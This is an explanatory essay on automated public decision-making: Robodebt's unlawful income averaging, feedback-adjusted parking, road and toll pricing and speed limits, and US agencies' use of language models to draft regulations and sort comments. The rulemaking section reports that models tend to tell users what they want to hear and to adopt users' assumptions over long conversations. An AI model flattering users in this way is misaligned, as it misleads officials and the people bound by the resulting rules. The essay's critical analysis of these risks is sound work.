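Robodebt required recipients to show that they did not owe a debt, whereas officers had previously had to establish that one existed. Some recipients had to account for earnings from as long as five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed or would not help. The department left the compliance team's telephone number off its letters so that people would respond online.

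Many people never saw the letters, because the department used old postal addresses or online accounts that former recipients no longer checked. When they didn't reply, the software averaged their income. Others logged on and confirmed their annual income because it was correct, without any warning that this would also lead to averaging. By 27 January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those who had gone through the online system.

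Debt collection was also largely automatic. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* quotes the inquiry's finding that software generated most of the garnishee notices, which order a bank or the tax office to hand over a person's money. The inquiry also learned that several people had died by suicide after the department raised debts against them.

#### The legal finding and the cost

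Government lawyers had warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be lawful. The proposal that went to Cabinet left out averaging and stated that no new legislation was needed. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates government agencies, concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official had intentionally misled colleagues preparing the Cabinet proposal, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It found that both had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and that four other people referred by the inquiry had not.

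The government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019, after its Solicitor-General advised that aspects of the process broke the law. The inquiry called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

The Federal Court judgment *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026) gives the final figures. The government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them. It later repaid the money, paid another $112 million under a 2021 settlement, and agreed to pay up to $548.5 million more under a settlement the court approved in June 2026. When the department recalculated the debts from better evidence, it found that some recipients did owe money, but averaging could not show which ones.

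#### Automation without a check

The error predated automation. A manual version of the scheme in 2015 used the same averaging when people failed to respond, and produced the same kind of debt. Automation greatly increased the number of people affected. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notices a week, as many as the files its officers had once reviewed in a year.

The scheme's feedback loop had a target for savings but no working check on whether debts were correct. Managers measured success by the number of reviews completed and the money saved, and a false debt improved both figures. A whistleblower reported in January 2017 that staff were not allowed to compare the software's results with evidence that recipients or employers had already supplied. Tribunals repeatedly rejected averaging as proof of a debt, but the department kept using it.

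Before sending the first large batch of notices, the department could have checked its method at little expense by picking a few hundred averaged debts at random, obtaining the payslips from employers and recalculating the debts. The 2015 pilots had given it a reason to do so, because only about 40 percent of people made contact. This implied that around 60 percent of the planned cases would end in debts that were probably inaccurate. Appeals were a poor substitute for this check, because people who had never received a letter could hardly challenge it.

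The inquiry recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear route to review, plain-language explanations, and published business rules and algorithms that independent experts could examine. It also suggested a body to audit such systems. Publishing the rules might have exposed the averaging early. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who wrote about the scheme in 2017, recalls on Austaxpolicy that he thought the agency "couldn't possibly have" used averaging.

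## Rules that adjust themselves to results

Robodebt's software never corrected its own rule. Systems with adaptive standards can, but they differ in how much they can change. The simplest change a number in a formula that people wrote, such as the hourly price of parking on a street. A more capable system could choose among rules, for example by switching to a two-hour time limit if higher prices failed to free up spaces. A system could even change the goal, from keeping spaces open for drivers to moving buses quickly along the street.

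The public systems with the best-documented adjustment rules change only a number. San Francisco's parking prices, Singapore's road charges, the express tolls near Seattle and the variable speed limits on English motorways all work this way. So do central banks, whose committees change an interest rate but not the inflation target. The Dutch system for detecting benefits fraud came closer to choosing among rules, because it could learn new grounds for suspecting a claimant. The United Arab Emirates plans to go further, with software that proposes amendments to legal texts, but software does not choose the goal in any of these cases.

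When software can change only a number in a rule, officials can limit the damage in advance. San Francisco capped its meters at $6 an hour, so no driver could pay more, however badly the pricing rule worked. It is much harder to limit the effects of software that can switch to a different rule.

### The simplest adjustment rule

A city that wants 70 percent of the parking spaces on a street to be occupied could set the price like this:

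new price = old price + k × (measured occupancy − target)

The constant k is how many dollars the price moves for each percentage point of the gap. Suppose parking costs $3 an hour, 90 percent of the spaces are full, and each extra dollar lowers occupancy by 10 points. The right price is therefore $5, though the city doesn't know this. The table shows the starting point and the first two adjustments for three values of k.

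| k | Hourly price | Occupancy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | $3.00, $4.00, $4.50 | 90%, 80%, 75% | 20, 10, 5 |
| 0.15 | $3.00, $6.00, $4.50 | 90%, 60%, 75% | 20, −10, 5 |
| 0.25 | $3.00, $8.00, $0.50 | 90%, 40%, 115% | 20, −30, 45 |

With k at 0.05, the price rises slowly towards $5. At 0.15 it overshoots, but each miss is half the size of the one before. At 0.25 each miss is larger than the last, so the system is unstable. Since a street can't be 115 percent full, occupancy would stop at 100 percent, and the next price would be 0.50 + 0.25 × 30 = $8 again. The price would then alternate between $8 and 50 cents indefinitely, with the street more than half empty in one period and completely full in the next.

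Each adjustment multiplies the gap by 1 − ks, where s is the number of points by which an extra dollar lowers occupancy. The gap shrinks only if this multiplier is between −1 and 1, so k must be less than 2/s, which is 0.20 here. The ideal value is 0.10, which would take the price to $5 in one step. But a city rarely knows s beforehand. If drivers were twice as sensitive to price, a k of 0.15 would double the gap with each adjustment. A cautious city therefore picks a small k and accepts that the price will take longer to reach the right level.

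Delay makes the safe range of k smaller. If the city needs a full period to process its sensor data, each new price responds to the occupancy of one period earlier. With k at 0.05, the gap then runs 20, 10, 0, −5, −5, −2.5, 0. The price overshoots because the city is still responding to crowding that has ended. With k at 0.15, which worked without the delay, the gap runs 20, −10, −40, −25, 35, and the swings keep growing. The largest safe value of k has fallen from 0.20 to 0.10. The city can correct less of the gap each time, as Meadows's car dealer did, or wait until drivers have responded to one price before setting the next.

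### Parking prices in San Francisco

San Francisco did both in SFpark, a pilot that covered about 6,000 metered spaces, a quarter of the city's total. Sensors in the ground recorded when each space was occupied. About every eight weeks, the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA) used the average occupancy of each block to set its prices, with separate prices for mornings, early afternoons and late afternoons. The SFMTA's *SFpark Pilot Project Evaluation* (2014) gives the rule:

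| Average occupancy | Change in hourly price |
|---|---|
| 80–100% | Up $0.25 |
| 60–80% | None |
| 30–60% | Down $0.25 |
| Under 30% | Down $0.50 |

Prices had to stay between 25 cents and $6. Because the steps are fixed, a block that is 81 percent full gets the same increase as one that is completely full. The fixed steps make the rule slow, since a block that started at $2 would need 16 adjustments, or about two and a half years, to reach $6. They also make the rule very stable. A 25-cent increase could move a block from above the 20-point target range to below it only if each extra dollar lowered occupancy by more than 80 points.

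Between spring 2011 and spring 2013, the SFMTA made ten adjustments and compared the pilot areas with two control areas that kept their old meters and pricing. The share of time blocks spent in the target range rose by 31 percent in the pilot areas and by 6 percent in the control areas. The share of time blocks were at least 90 percent full fell by 16 percent in the pilot areas and rose by 51 percent in the control areas. The average meter price fell from $2.69 to $2.58.

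Streets in the Fillmore district responded very differently to price changes. On the half of its blocks where prices rose, the price went from $2 to about $3.60 and occupancy fell from roughly 85 to 70 percent, or about 9 points per dollar. On the blocks where prices fell, the morning price dropped by $1.33 and occupancy rose by only 4 points. Around midday, occupancy on those blocks fell by 7 points despite a 72-cent price cut. Some of this is probably chance, because unusually full blocks tend to become less full whatever the city does. Still, the figures suggest that no single value of k would have suited every street, which is a good argument for small steps.

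The pricing rule produced only part of the improvement, because SFpark also brought longer time limits, meters that were easier to pay at, and live information about available spaces. The SFMTA, which was evaluating its own project, warned that the city was recovering from a recession and that its downtown had no comparable control area. Reported search times fell by 43 percent in the pilot areas and 13 percent in the control areas, but the pilot areas had much more room to improve because their search times started at nearly 12 minutes, compared with little more than 6 in the control areas.

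Introducing a parking charge had a larger effect than adjusting it. On blocks where the city installed meters for the first time, the share of time that parking was too full fell from 90 percent to 15 percent. Price also has no effect on drivers who don't pay it. On blocks where drivers paid for at least 85 percent of the time they were parked, the time the block was too full fell by 45 percent, almost three times the fall across all the pilot areas.

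The rule relies on average occupancy, a weakness that better prices can't fix. If a block is full for half the afternoon and 40 percent full for the other half, its average is 70 percent, so the rule doesn't change the price even though nobody can find a space half the time. The city could use shorter time bands, but drivers would then have more prices to keep track of.

San Francisco kept the approach after the pilot. Parking Reform Atlas describes a version for motorcycle spaces in which the price changes in 10-cent steps and the maximum is one-fifth of that for cars.

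### Road charges in Singapore

Singapore's Electronic Road Pricing (ERP) system charges drivers for using busy roads at busy times and adjusts the charges according to traffic speed. The Land Transport Authority's *Revised ERP Rates from 23 March 2026* (2026) gives target speeds of 45 to 65 kilometres per hour on expressways and 20 to 30 on arterial roads. The charge should go up when traffic is slower than the target range, and can come down when traffic is faster because the road has room to spare.

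LTA officials review the speeds roughly every quarter and announce new charges, so software doesn't change the charges automatically. Recent increases have been S$1 at a time. Traffic speeds in October 2025 led to increases at four locations from 2 January 2026, as the LTA announced in *Revised ERP Rates from 24 November 2025*. Speeds in April 2026 led to further increases from 29 June, according to *Revised ERP Rates from 2 June 2026*.

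With a lag of two to three months, a new charge can take effect after traffic has changed again, as it does during school holidays. The LTA therefore lowers some charges before the holidays because it expects fewer cars. This adds open-loop control to a feedback loop, which is sensible when a change in demand is this predictable.

The return of charges to the Orchard shopping district shows how much discretion officials keep. Driving there had been free since the pandemic restrictions of April 2020. Speeds fell below the target range in October 2025 and stayed there. In March 2026 the LTA said it was watching the area closely, and in *Revised ERP Rates from 7 September 2026* it reintroduced a weekday charge of S$1 between 11 a.m. and 7 p.m. An automatic rule with quarterly reviews would have restored the charge months earlier. Waiting allowed officials to check that the congestion was not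 temporary, but it left drivers with almost a year of slow traffic.

In April 2026 a member of parliament, Rachel Ong, asked whether the government would reconsider the timing of a S$1 increase, given rising petrol prices. The acting transport minister, Siow (2026), replied in *Reviewing Implementation of Increase in ERP Rates* that the charges are meant to manage congestion. The loop can already take petrol prices partly into account, because if expensive petrol keeps people off the roads, traffic will speed up and the charge can fall. But Ong was also asking about the cost to motorists, and a target range for speed does not account for what drivers can afford.

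SingSaver's *ERP Rates & Timings 2026* (2026), a consumer guide, describes a move from roadside gantries to a satellite-based system with a unit in each vehicle, though the LTA's 2026 notices still set charges by gantry. Satellite positioning could allow charges based on distance or on many more roads. It would also raise the privacy problem that O'Reilly saw in speed enforcement.

### A toll that changes every five minutes

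The express lanes on Interstate 405, east of Seattle, run beside free lanes, and drivers can pay to use them when they are in a hurry. Cook and Li (2023), in *Value Pricing or Lexus Lanes*, explain how the toll works:

1. Sensors in the road surface measure the speed and number of vehicles.
2. Every five minutes, an algorithm computes a price for each combination of entry and exit points, based on the worst congestion along the route.
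3. The software rounds the price to the nearest 25 cents and keeps it between a minimum and a maximum.
4. Electronic signs show the price, and each driver decides whether to pay it.

The goal is to keep the average speed in the express lanes above 45 miles per hour for at least 90 percent of peak hours, but the lanes have usually missed it. The University of Minnesota's *I-405 Traffic Data and Corridor Performance Analysis* (2018), an independent evaluation for the state legislature, found that they met the speed 85 percent of the time northbound and 78 percent southbound in the first half of 2017. The carpool lanes they replaced had met it 69 and 67 percent of the time, but the state had also added a lane on part of the route and tightened the carpool rules, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the toll.

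The evaluation found that the algorithm responded too slowly as traffic built up. Drivers lock in a price when they enter the lanes, and by the end of a trip the posted price could be as much as $4 higher. The earlier price was therefore too low to discourage drivers from entering a lane that was about to jam. Updating the price every five minutes doesn't help much if each driver's decision affects traffic 15 miles down the road and a quarter of an hour later.

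The other problem was the maximum toll, then $10, which the algorithm charged during 15 percent of peak hours. Once the toll reaches the maximum, it can't rise further to discourage more drivers. In March 2024 the state raised the minimum toll to $1 and the maximum to $15. The Washington State Transportation Commission's *2026 Annual Tolling Report* (2026) shows that I-405 still met the target speed only 83 percent of the time in the first half of 2025. Traffic in the area has grown, so the figure might have been lower without the increase, but the higher maximum was clearly not enough. *What changes are being considered*, from the state transportation department (WSDOT), describes a proposal to raise the maximum to $18.

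Critics call express lanes "Lexus lanes" because they expect the lanes to help rich drivers and hurt everyone else. Cook and Li tested this with a model of the morning commute, based on toll records from 2019. They compared a road with tolled express lanes to one with the same number of lanes, all free. Tolls left drivers worse off by $29,100 a day but raised $37,600, for a net gain of $8,500 if the public gets the full benefit of the revenue. Drivers from the poorest quarter of neighbourhoods gained the most.

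This result depends largely on geography and on the second step of the algorithm. Poorer drivers tend to make longer trips on I-405, and long trips cost less per minute saved because the price reflects the worst congestion on the route rather than its length. Between 7 and 8 a.m., a typical driver paid 48 cents per minute saved on the full southbound route and $14.65 on one of the shortest routes. The estimate relies on a model of how drivers choose and uses neighbourhood income in place of each driver's own, but the difference in price per minute comes directly from the records.

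### Speed limits on English motorways

Variable speed limits use the same kind of loop to adjust a legal limit instead of a price. On the busiest English motorways, when sensors detect vehicles slowing down or bunching together, the control system lowers the limit on the overhead signs, perhaps from 70 miles per hour to 50, so that drivers approach the queue more slowly and evenly. The system raises the limit again when traffic is flowing. Cameras catch drivers who ignore the limit, so the limit they enforce must always match the one on the signs.

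For several years, some variable speed cameras in England recorded drivers as speeding after the limit had changed, because of a slight delay between the signs and the cameras. National Highways, the government-owned company that runs England's motorways and major A roads, confirmed the fault in *Fix being rolled out after variable speed camera anomaly* (2025). In an example from Highways News' *National Highways admits to thousands of drivers being incorrectly fined for speeding*, the sign shows 60 while the camera is still enforcing 40. A driver doing 55 would be obeying the sign but would be recorded as breaking the limit by 15 miles per hour.

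National Highways counted about 2,650 false activations since 2021, or roughly one in 2,300 of the more than 6 million activations on the affected roads. Not all of the false activations led to a penalty. The roads minister, Lightwood, says in *Speed enforcement on the Strategic Road Network* that the company discovered the fault only after a driver challenged a speeding offence on the M5. The company told the transport department in September 2025, established by mid-October that the problem was national, and then had its supplier stop sending the cameras' data to the police.

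The consequences were much larger than one would expect from the error rate. Police chiefs told the affected forces to cancel cases in progress, including those the fault hadn't affected. Tens of thousands of drivers had their speed awareness courses cancelled, and the police dropped thousands of fines and prosecutions. Most of those drivers had probably been speeding, but people now knew that some of the records were wrong, and the police had no way yet to tell which ones.

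The system already had a human check. According to the government's guidance, *National Highways variable speed camera anomaly*, police officers examine the evidence before deciding whether to prosecute. An officer who saw the driver's speed next to the limit stored in the camera would have had no reason to suspect that the sign had shown a different limit. National Highways has since developed a data check to prevent wrongful prosecutions.

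A camera enforcing a fixed limit of 70 can't develop this fault, because the limit never changes. The more often a rule changes, the more important it is that the people obeying it and the machines enforcing it have the same version. Under the personalised speed limits that Casey and Niblett imagine, each driver and the cameras would need to have the same limit for that driver's car.

### Who may change the formula

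In Washington State, the algorithm calculates the toll using rules that people set. The legislature set the speed goal in a statute. The Transportation Commission, a public board, sets the minimum and maximum tolls and decides which carpools travel free. Engineers at WSDOT determine how steeply the toll climbs between the limits.

This arrangement offers one way to fit constant updates into ordinary rulemaking, a question O'Reilly left open. The Washington State Legislature's regulation *WAC 468-270-077* contains the price range and the speed target, and provides that tolls "will automatically adjust" within that range. The commission therefore goes through the legal procedure once to set the range, and the algorithm can then change the price thousands of times without a new regulation. The regulation also requires the commission to review the tolls periodically against traffic in all the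 lanes.

The commission's vote on the $15 maximum in January 2024 suggests that the engineers' part deserves as much attention as the limits. Commission staff estimated that 4 to 8 percent of drivers were paying the existing maximum of $10. Commissioner Roy Jennings, who cast the only vote against the change, called that figure misleading because the algorithm has to start raising prices long before it reaches the maximum. The Columbian's *Seattle-area express tolls soon to go as high as $15* reports that WSDOT also planned to make tolls rise faster above $7. Drivers who never paid the maximum could therefore also pay more. People can learn little about their own tolls from a public vote on the range unless they also know how tolls rise within it.

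Some agencies publish toll formulas that drivers could check. The Orange County Transportation Authority's *405 Express Lanes Toll Policy*, which covers a different Interstate 405, in California, bases toll changes on 12 weeks of traffic counts. The toll for a given hour of the week falls by 85 cents if a two-lane section carries 2,720 vehicles or fewer in that hour, both in at least six of those weeks and on average over all 12. But a toll based on 12 weeks of data can't respond to a crash the same day.

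A published formula can also restrain politicians. ACCESS Magazine argues that because demand determines SFpark's prices, politicians can't simply raise them to bring in more money. This holds as long as the target stays the same. The SFMTA's board set the range within which its director of transportation could change prices. A city that wanted more revenue could lower the target from 60–80 percent occupancy to 50–70 percent, which would raise prices on many blocks, and still truthfully say that prices respond to demand.

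No formula can determine what should happen when the system keeps missing its target. Frost argues in *I-405 toll lanes are not working for most drivers*, a paper for the free-market think tank Washington Policy Center, that state law required the lanes to meet the speed goal and that the state should have ended the tolls when the lanes missed it. For the same shortfall, the University of Minnesota recommended a faster algorithm, separate tolls for each segment and a higher maximum toll. The speed data can't settle this disagreement, which is partly about what the law meant and partly about whether a road that moves more vehicles but misses its speed goal is a success.

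In summer 2027 the state plans to connect the I-405 lanes with those on State Route 167, creating a corridor of more than 50 miles, and to charge by segment. A trip along the whole corridor, from Puyallup to Lynnwood, could cost more than $50, according to KIRO 7's *Get ready, drivers* (2026). Segment tolls should control traffic better, because each toll can reflect conditions on its own stretch of road. But they may end the bargain on long trips that helped poorer drivers benefit most in Cook and Li's study, even if the speed target, the sensors and the five-minute updates stay the same.

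## Drafting regulations with language models

Software on Interstate 405 changes a toll within limits that a regulation sets, but a language model can draft the regulation itself. American agencies already use models to help draft regulations, and some officials have wanted models to do nearly all of the work. Whether that is wise depends mainly on whether the people who receive a draft can identify its flaws.

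In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, Ascher (2026) suggests that an agency should not give a model a task if checking the answer takes about as much work as doing the task. A lawyer can check whether a model has interpreted one court decision correctly by reading the decision. But to check a model's claim that a rule is consistent with every relevant decision, the lawyer has to repeat the search of the case law.

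### What a model can do at each step

Suppose OSHA is writing a rule on heat in warehouses. A model could help with five tasks:

| Task | Error a reviewer would probably notice | Error a reviewer could easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Find overlapping provisions | The model lists a provision that has nothing to do with heat | The model leaves out a provision that already requires rest breaks |
| Draft the preamble | A cited study doesn't exist | A study that points the other way is missing |
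| Draft the legal text | A cross-reference leads to the wrong section | An "and" should be an "or" |
| Sort the comments | The software files a union's comment under "employers" | A serious objection sits among 3,000 form letters |
| Propose replies | The reply misquotes the comment | The reply fluently defends a provision that OSHA ought to change |

Many of the errors that reviewers miss are omissions. A reviewer given a list of eleven overlapping provisions can check each one, but the list won't show that a twelfth is missing. OSHA could estimate how often this happens by running the model on a part of its rulebook that staff know thoroughly. If the model found 45 of 50 known overlaps, staff should expect it to miss roughly one in ten elsewhere, though they wouldn't know which ones.

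An early mistake also carries into later steps. Ascher notes that the Treasury has reported a tool that both identifies regulations to repeal and drafts the documents. If such a tool picks the wrong regulation, it will then write a confidently worded argument for repealing it.

The preamble is the part of a regulation best suited to a model, since it is long, explanatory and similar to much existing text. It is also where a model's tendency to agree with users does the most damage. Ascher warns that models tend to tell users what they want to hear, and that over a long conversation they can come to treat a user's assumptions as established facts. Agency lawyers also write one-sided preambles to defend decisions that someone else has made, but a lawyer who finds a study that undermines the decision will usually mention it to a manager.

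Ascher recommends asking the model for the best objections before asking for a conclusion, asking it the same question several times, and showing reviewers the prompts as well as the draft. Showing the prompts is probably the most useful. A reviewer who sees that a colleague asked for "a strong case for a 32°C limit" knows that the draft was written to argue for that limit. Repeating a question exposes errors that vary between answers, but if the model overlooks the same study every time, the answers will seem to confirm each other.

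Every word of a regulation can change what people are required to do. Suppose a draft requires a break when the temperature exceeds 32°C *and* the shift exceeds four hours. Someone who works a three-hour shift at 38°C gets no break. If the draft said "or" instead, the employer would owe a break on every shift longer than four hours, even in winter. Both versions read well. Drafters could catch this kind of error as programmers do, by writing down twenty situations with the intended result for each and checking the draft against them. This takes little effort, but it can't reveal problems in situations that nobody thought to include.

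### Sorting comments

Agencies' use of AI is most advanced in analysing public comments. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), which excerpts a Bloomberg report, describes a tool at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that judges whether each commenter supports a proposal, opposes it or is neutral. The Department of Transportation uses AI agents to categorise comments and detect their sentiment.

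An agency must consider and answer the significant comments on a proposed rule, but it doesn't have to follow the majority. Sentiment is therefore legally the least useful thing to know about a comment, and one engineer's letter can matter more than 30,000 postcards. The Office of Personnel Management issued *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service* (2026), which makes it easier to dismiss career staff in policy positions, even though about 94 percent of the 40,500 comments opposed it.

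Mistakes by software that reviews public comments are hard to find when only a few comments raise objections that a court would expect the agency to answer. In a hypothetical example, an agency receives 40,000 comments, and 20 of them raise such objections. The software overlooks five of the 20 but handles every other comment correctly, so it is about 99.99 percent accurate. If staff check a random sample of 500 comments, they have only about a 6 percent chance of seeing even one of the five. They would very likely conclude that the software works, but a court could still strike down the rule.

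Ascher proposes two better checks. The agency could run the software on an old rulemaking and compare the result with its own earlier analysis, or it could pick out comments it independently considers significant and see whether the software's summary covers them. In the example, staff who already knew of eight important letters from industry engineers and medical researchers would have a good chance of noticing that two were missing.

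The British government has compared its own tool, Consult, with human readers. In 2025 the Scottish Government used Consult on responses from more than 2,000 people to a consultation about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures. The software proposed themes, officials corrected them, and the software assigned each response to the themes. Officials also reviewed every response. The British government reported that the software and the officials usually agreed, and that their disagreements had a negligible effect on the ranking of themes.

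Checking whether a tool ranks themes correctly is a reasonable test if officials want to know what most people are worried about. It is a weak test for American rulemaking, because the tool could pass and still miss the single comment that shows a rule to be unworkable. The Scottish officials had also corrected the themes before the software sorted anything, so the result reflects their work as well as the software's.

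Using models to draft replies to public comments can lead an agency to reject good suggestions. When the Department of Transportation revised its rulemaking procedures, it changed the rule at one commenter's request after someone read the comment and thought it was right. If staff had told a model to draft rebuttals to all 18 comments, it would probably have produced a plausible reason to reject that one too. An agency that uses models for replies should at least have them list the comments that might justify a change before they defend the rule.

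### The Transportation Department's plan

In December 2025, more than 100 employees of the Department of Transportation watched a demonstration of Google's Gemini model. According to ProPublica, which revealed the plan on 26 January 2026, the presenter told them that Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work of writing regulations. He asked the audience for a topic and typed in some keywords, and Gemini produced a document resembling a notice of proposed rulemaking. One employee recalled that it seemed to lack the regulation itself, the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations.

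At a meeting the following month, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said he wanted rules to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, and that getting a draft out of Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes. According to notes of the meeting, he also said that the department didn't need "a very good rule", only one that was "good enough", and that "we're flooding the zone". The department did not respond to ProPublica's request for comment.

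The missing text has attracted a lot of ridicule, but it is weak evidence of what models can do, and there are better reasons to doubt the plan. Nobody could draft a regulation well from a few keywords, and a current model given the statute, the existing rules and clear instructions could certainly produce regulatory text.

Writing the text takes up a fairly small part of the time needed to make a regulation. Much of OSHA's work on a standard, for example, goes into worksite visits, surveys and feasibility analysis, and Gemini can't make the visits. An agency could still send a draft to the White House in 30 days by skipping the investigation, but the preamble would then have little evidence to explain. Repealing a rule may take less new research, so language models could save more time there, although a repeal also needs good reasons.

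The remaining 10 to 20 percent of the work is also the hardest part to do with fewer people. Since President Trump returned to office, the department had lost a net of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers. One employee understood the plan to mean that staff would "proofread this machine product". A newcomer can catch a misspelt name or a broken citation, but noticing that a draft on gas pipelines omits a known cause of explosions takes someone who knows pipelines. Even for an expert, proofreading is a poor way to find omissions.

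Several academics defended the plan, telling ProPublica that a model could save time as a closely supervised research assistant. But Mike Horton, the department's acting chief AI officer until August 2025, compared it to having "a high school intern" write the rules.

Zerzan called the department the "point of the spear" of a wider federal effort. Four senior technology officials in the administration said they knew of no plan to use AI for rulemaking at other agencies, and two of them were sceptical of his claim. One called it "very much a marketing thing".

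An employee briefed on the matter told ProPublica that the US Department of Transportation had already used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration rule, which had not yet been published. The department has since issued new rulemaking procedures and announced in June 2026 that it was rescinding part of its long-standing civil rights regulations, as Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026) reports. The department's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Five Actions* presents proposed rules on licensing commercial space activity. It does not seem to be public knowledge whether Gemini drafted any part of these, or what became of the aviation rule.

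### The deregulation tool

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk led, proposed using AI to help eliminate half of all federal regulations by January 2026, according to a DOGE presentation that the *Washington Post* obtained in the summer of 2025. DOGE expected to save 93 percent of the working hours involved.

DOGE's tool was called SweetREX, after Christopher Sweet, the third-year economics undergraduate who created it, and it ran mainly on Gemini. Skerry, in *Trump's AI-ification of the Rulemaking Process*, describes what it was meant to do:

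1. Identify regulations to eliminate, using criteria that came from the President's instruction to rescind rules that agency heads consider unlawful.
2. Draft the proposal, or a "direct final rule", which an agency issues without a separate proposal first.
3. Analyse the public comments, which could number in the hundreds of thousands.
4. Draft the final rule.

Agencies could decide how much human oversight or approval to add. Even the first step requires serious legal judgment, because deciding that a regulation is unlawful means comparing it with the statute and with courts' interpretations of that statute. This resembles Ascher's example of a conclusion that a lawyer can't check without repeating the research.

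Accounts differ on how much agencies used the tool. James Goodwin and Arvind Salem, in Notice & Comment's *FAR from the APA*, write that DOGE used it to review more than a thousand sections of regulations at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), and reportedly to write all of the deregulatory documents at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Skerry, who works for Public Citizen, says the tool was still in development in August 2025 and that it is unclear whether HUD ever deployed it. Both accounts could be true if DOGE tested an early version on real regulations.

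According to Goodwin and Salem, staff had to justify in writing any disagreement with the tool's recommendations. This gives officials a reason to agree even when the tool is wrong, because disagreeing takes more work. Robodebt put a similar burden of explanation on welfare recipients rather than officials.

According to Ascher and Lewis's *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, DOGE's plan also allowed only 12 minutes for a person to review a deregulatory proposal and 0.01 seconds for each public comment. Most people can read about 3,000 words in 12 minutes, while a final rule often runs to hundreds of pages. At 0.01 seconds each, the 40,500 comments on the civil service rule would have taken less than seven minutes.

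DOGE expected agencies to send a large number of repeals to the White House for review in the autumn of 2025, but Ascher and Lewis found that this had not happened. They also quote DOGE's former general counsel, who wrote that agencies still need lawyers and policy experts to do substantial work after using every available AI tool. If that is right, the 93 percent figure was never realistic, and the most alarming version of AI rulemaking existed mostly as a proposal in a slide presentation.

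### How a court might judge an AI-written rule

No American court appears to have ruled yet on a challenge to a regulation for being written by a language model, so lawyers argue from older cases, mostly about human staff and computer models. Ascher and Lewis, of the legal policy group Governing for Impact, make the fullest case that an agency can't simply approve what a language model produces.

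Part of the argument relies only on existing law. A model that invents a fact or loses track of a long record can easily make a rule "arbitrary or capricious" in the ordinary sense.

Ascher and Lewis also rely on decisions about computer models, such as those that forecast air pollution. An agency that bases a rule on such a model has to explain the model's assumptions and defend its method. They infer that an agency using a language model must explain how it chose the model, how it wrote the prompts, how it checked the results and why it trusts them.

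This comparison fits some uses better than others. If OSHA asked a language model how many injuries a heat rule would prevent and used the number in its cost-benefit analysis, the old decisions would apply almost directly. If an official wrote four pages of notes and a model turned them into clean paragraphs, the agency would be relying on the notes, and agencies have never had to defend their use of word processors. Comment summaries are closer to the first case, because the agency relies on the software to establish that nobody raised any other objections. The federal appeals court in Washington has also said that depending on "severely skewed staff summaries" may breach an agency's duty to consider comments. The court was referring to summaries written by people, but its concern seems to apply equally to those written by software.

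Their last argument is weaker. Officials are not allowed to approach a rule with an "unalterably closed mind", and Ascher and Lewis suggest that a model prompted to defend a proposal has one. As far as they know, no challenger has ever met this standard. An agency would also answer that the standard applies to the official's mind, and that the official can overrule the model.

In *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, Ascher (2026) describes the arguments against rubber-stamping as reasonable but untested. The closest thing to a test is a decision about grants.

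In April 2025 the National Endowment for the Humanities cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. Justin Fox, a DOGE employee, had pasted descriptions of grants into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. He asked for a yes or no and a reason in under 120 characters. ChatGPT answered yes for an anthology of short fiction about the Holocaust by Jewish writers from the Soviet Union, on the grounds that it explored Jewish writers' engagement with the Holocaust and themes of memory and resilience.

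Government lawyers suggested that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. McMahon (2026), in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, rejected this and held that there was "no distinction to be drawn here between the Government and ChatGPT". DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. The judge found no evidence that Fox or his colleague had meaningfully reviewed ChatGPT's reasons, and the government could not name one grant that Fox had kept because he disagreed with those reasons. Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Slammed by Judge for AI Use in Cutting $100 Million* (2026) dates the ruling to 7 May.

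The decision does not settle what an agency must do when it uses a model to write a regulation. McMahon ruled that the cancellations violated the First and Fifth Amendments and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them, which would have been true even if Fox had sorted the grants by hand. But the ruling makes it much harder for an agency to blame a model for a bad rule. It also shows what evidence can expose rubber-stamping. The plaintiffs had the spreadsheets containing ChatGPT's answers and had questioned Fox under oath.

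### Dooling's argument

People who challenge a regulation seldom get evidence like that. They usually have to work from the record that the agency itself compiles. Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, argues that this could put the misuse of AI beyond the reach of the courts. Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026) reprints the abstract of the paper, which runs roughly as follows:

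1. To challenge a rule because the agency misused AI, a litigant has to know that AI helped to draft it.
2. Agencies do not acknowledge using AI in specific rulemakings.
3. The text doesn't give it away, because AI-generated writing can pass undetected.
4. Courts presume that agencies follow proper procedure, which reinforces the secrecy.
5. An agency could therefore hand policy decisions to a model, which Dooling thinks only people should make, and no court would find out.

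The first premise is true only of some legal challenges. If a preamble cites a study that doesn't exist, or fails to answer a serious objection, a litigant can attack the rule without knowing who wrote it. Knowing that AI was used matters when the complaint is that no official thought about the decision.

Congress requires agencies to publish inventories of how they use AI, but agencies don't disclose whether they used it on a particular rule. A litigant can learn from an inventory that the Department of Transportation sorts comments with AI agents, but that doesn't help much if the inventory doesn't name the rule.

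The third premise is hard to dispute and will probably grow stronger over time. An invented citation is a clue, but people get citations wrong too, and models will invent fewer citations as they improve.

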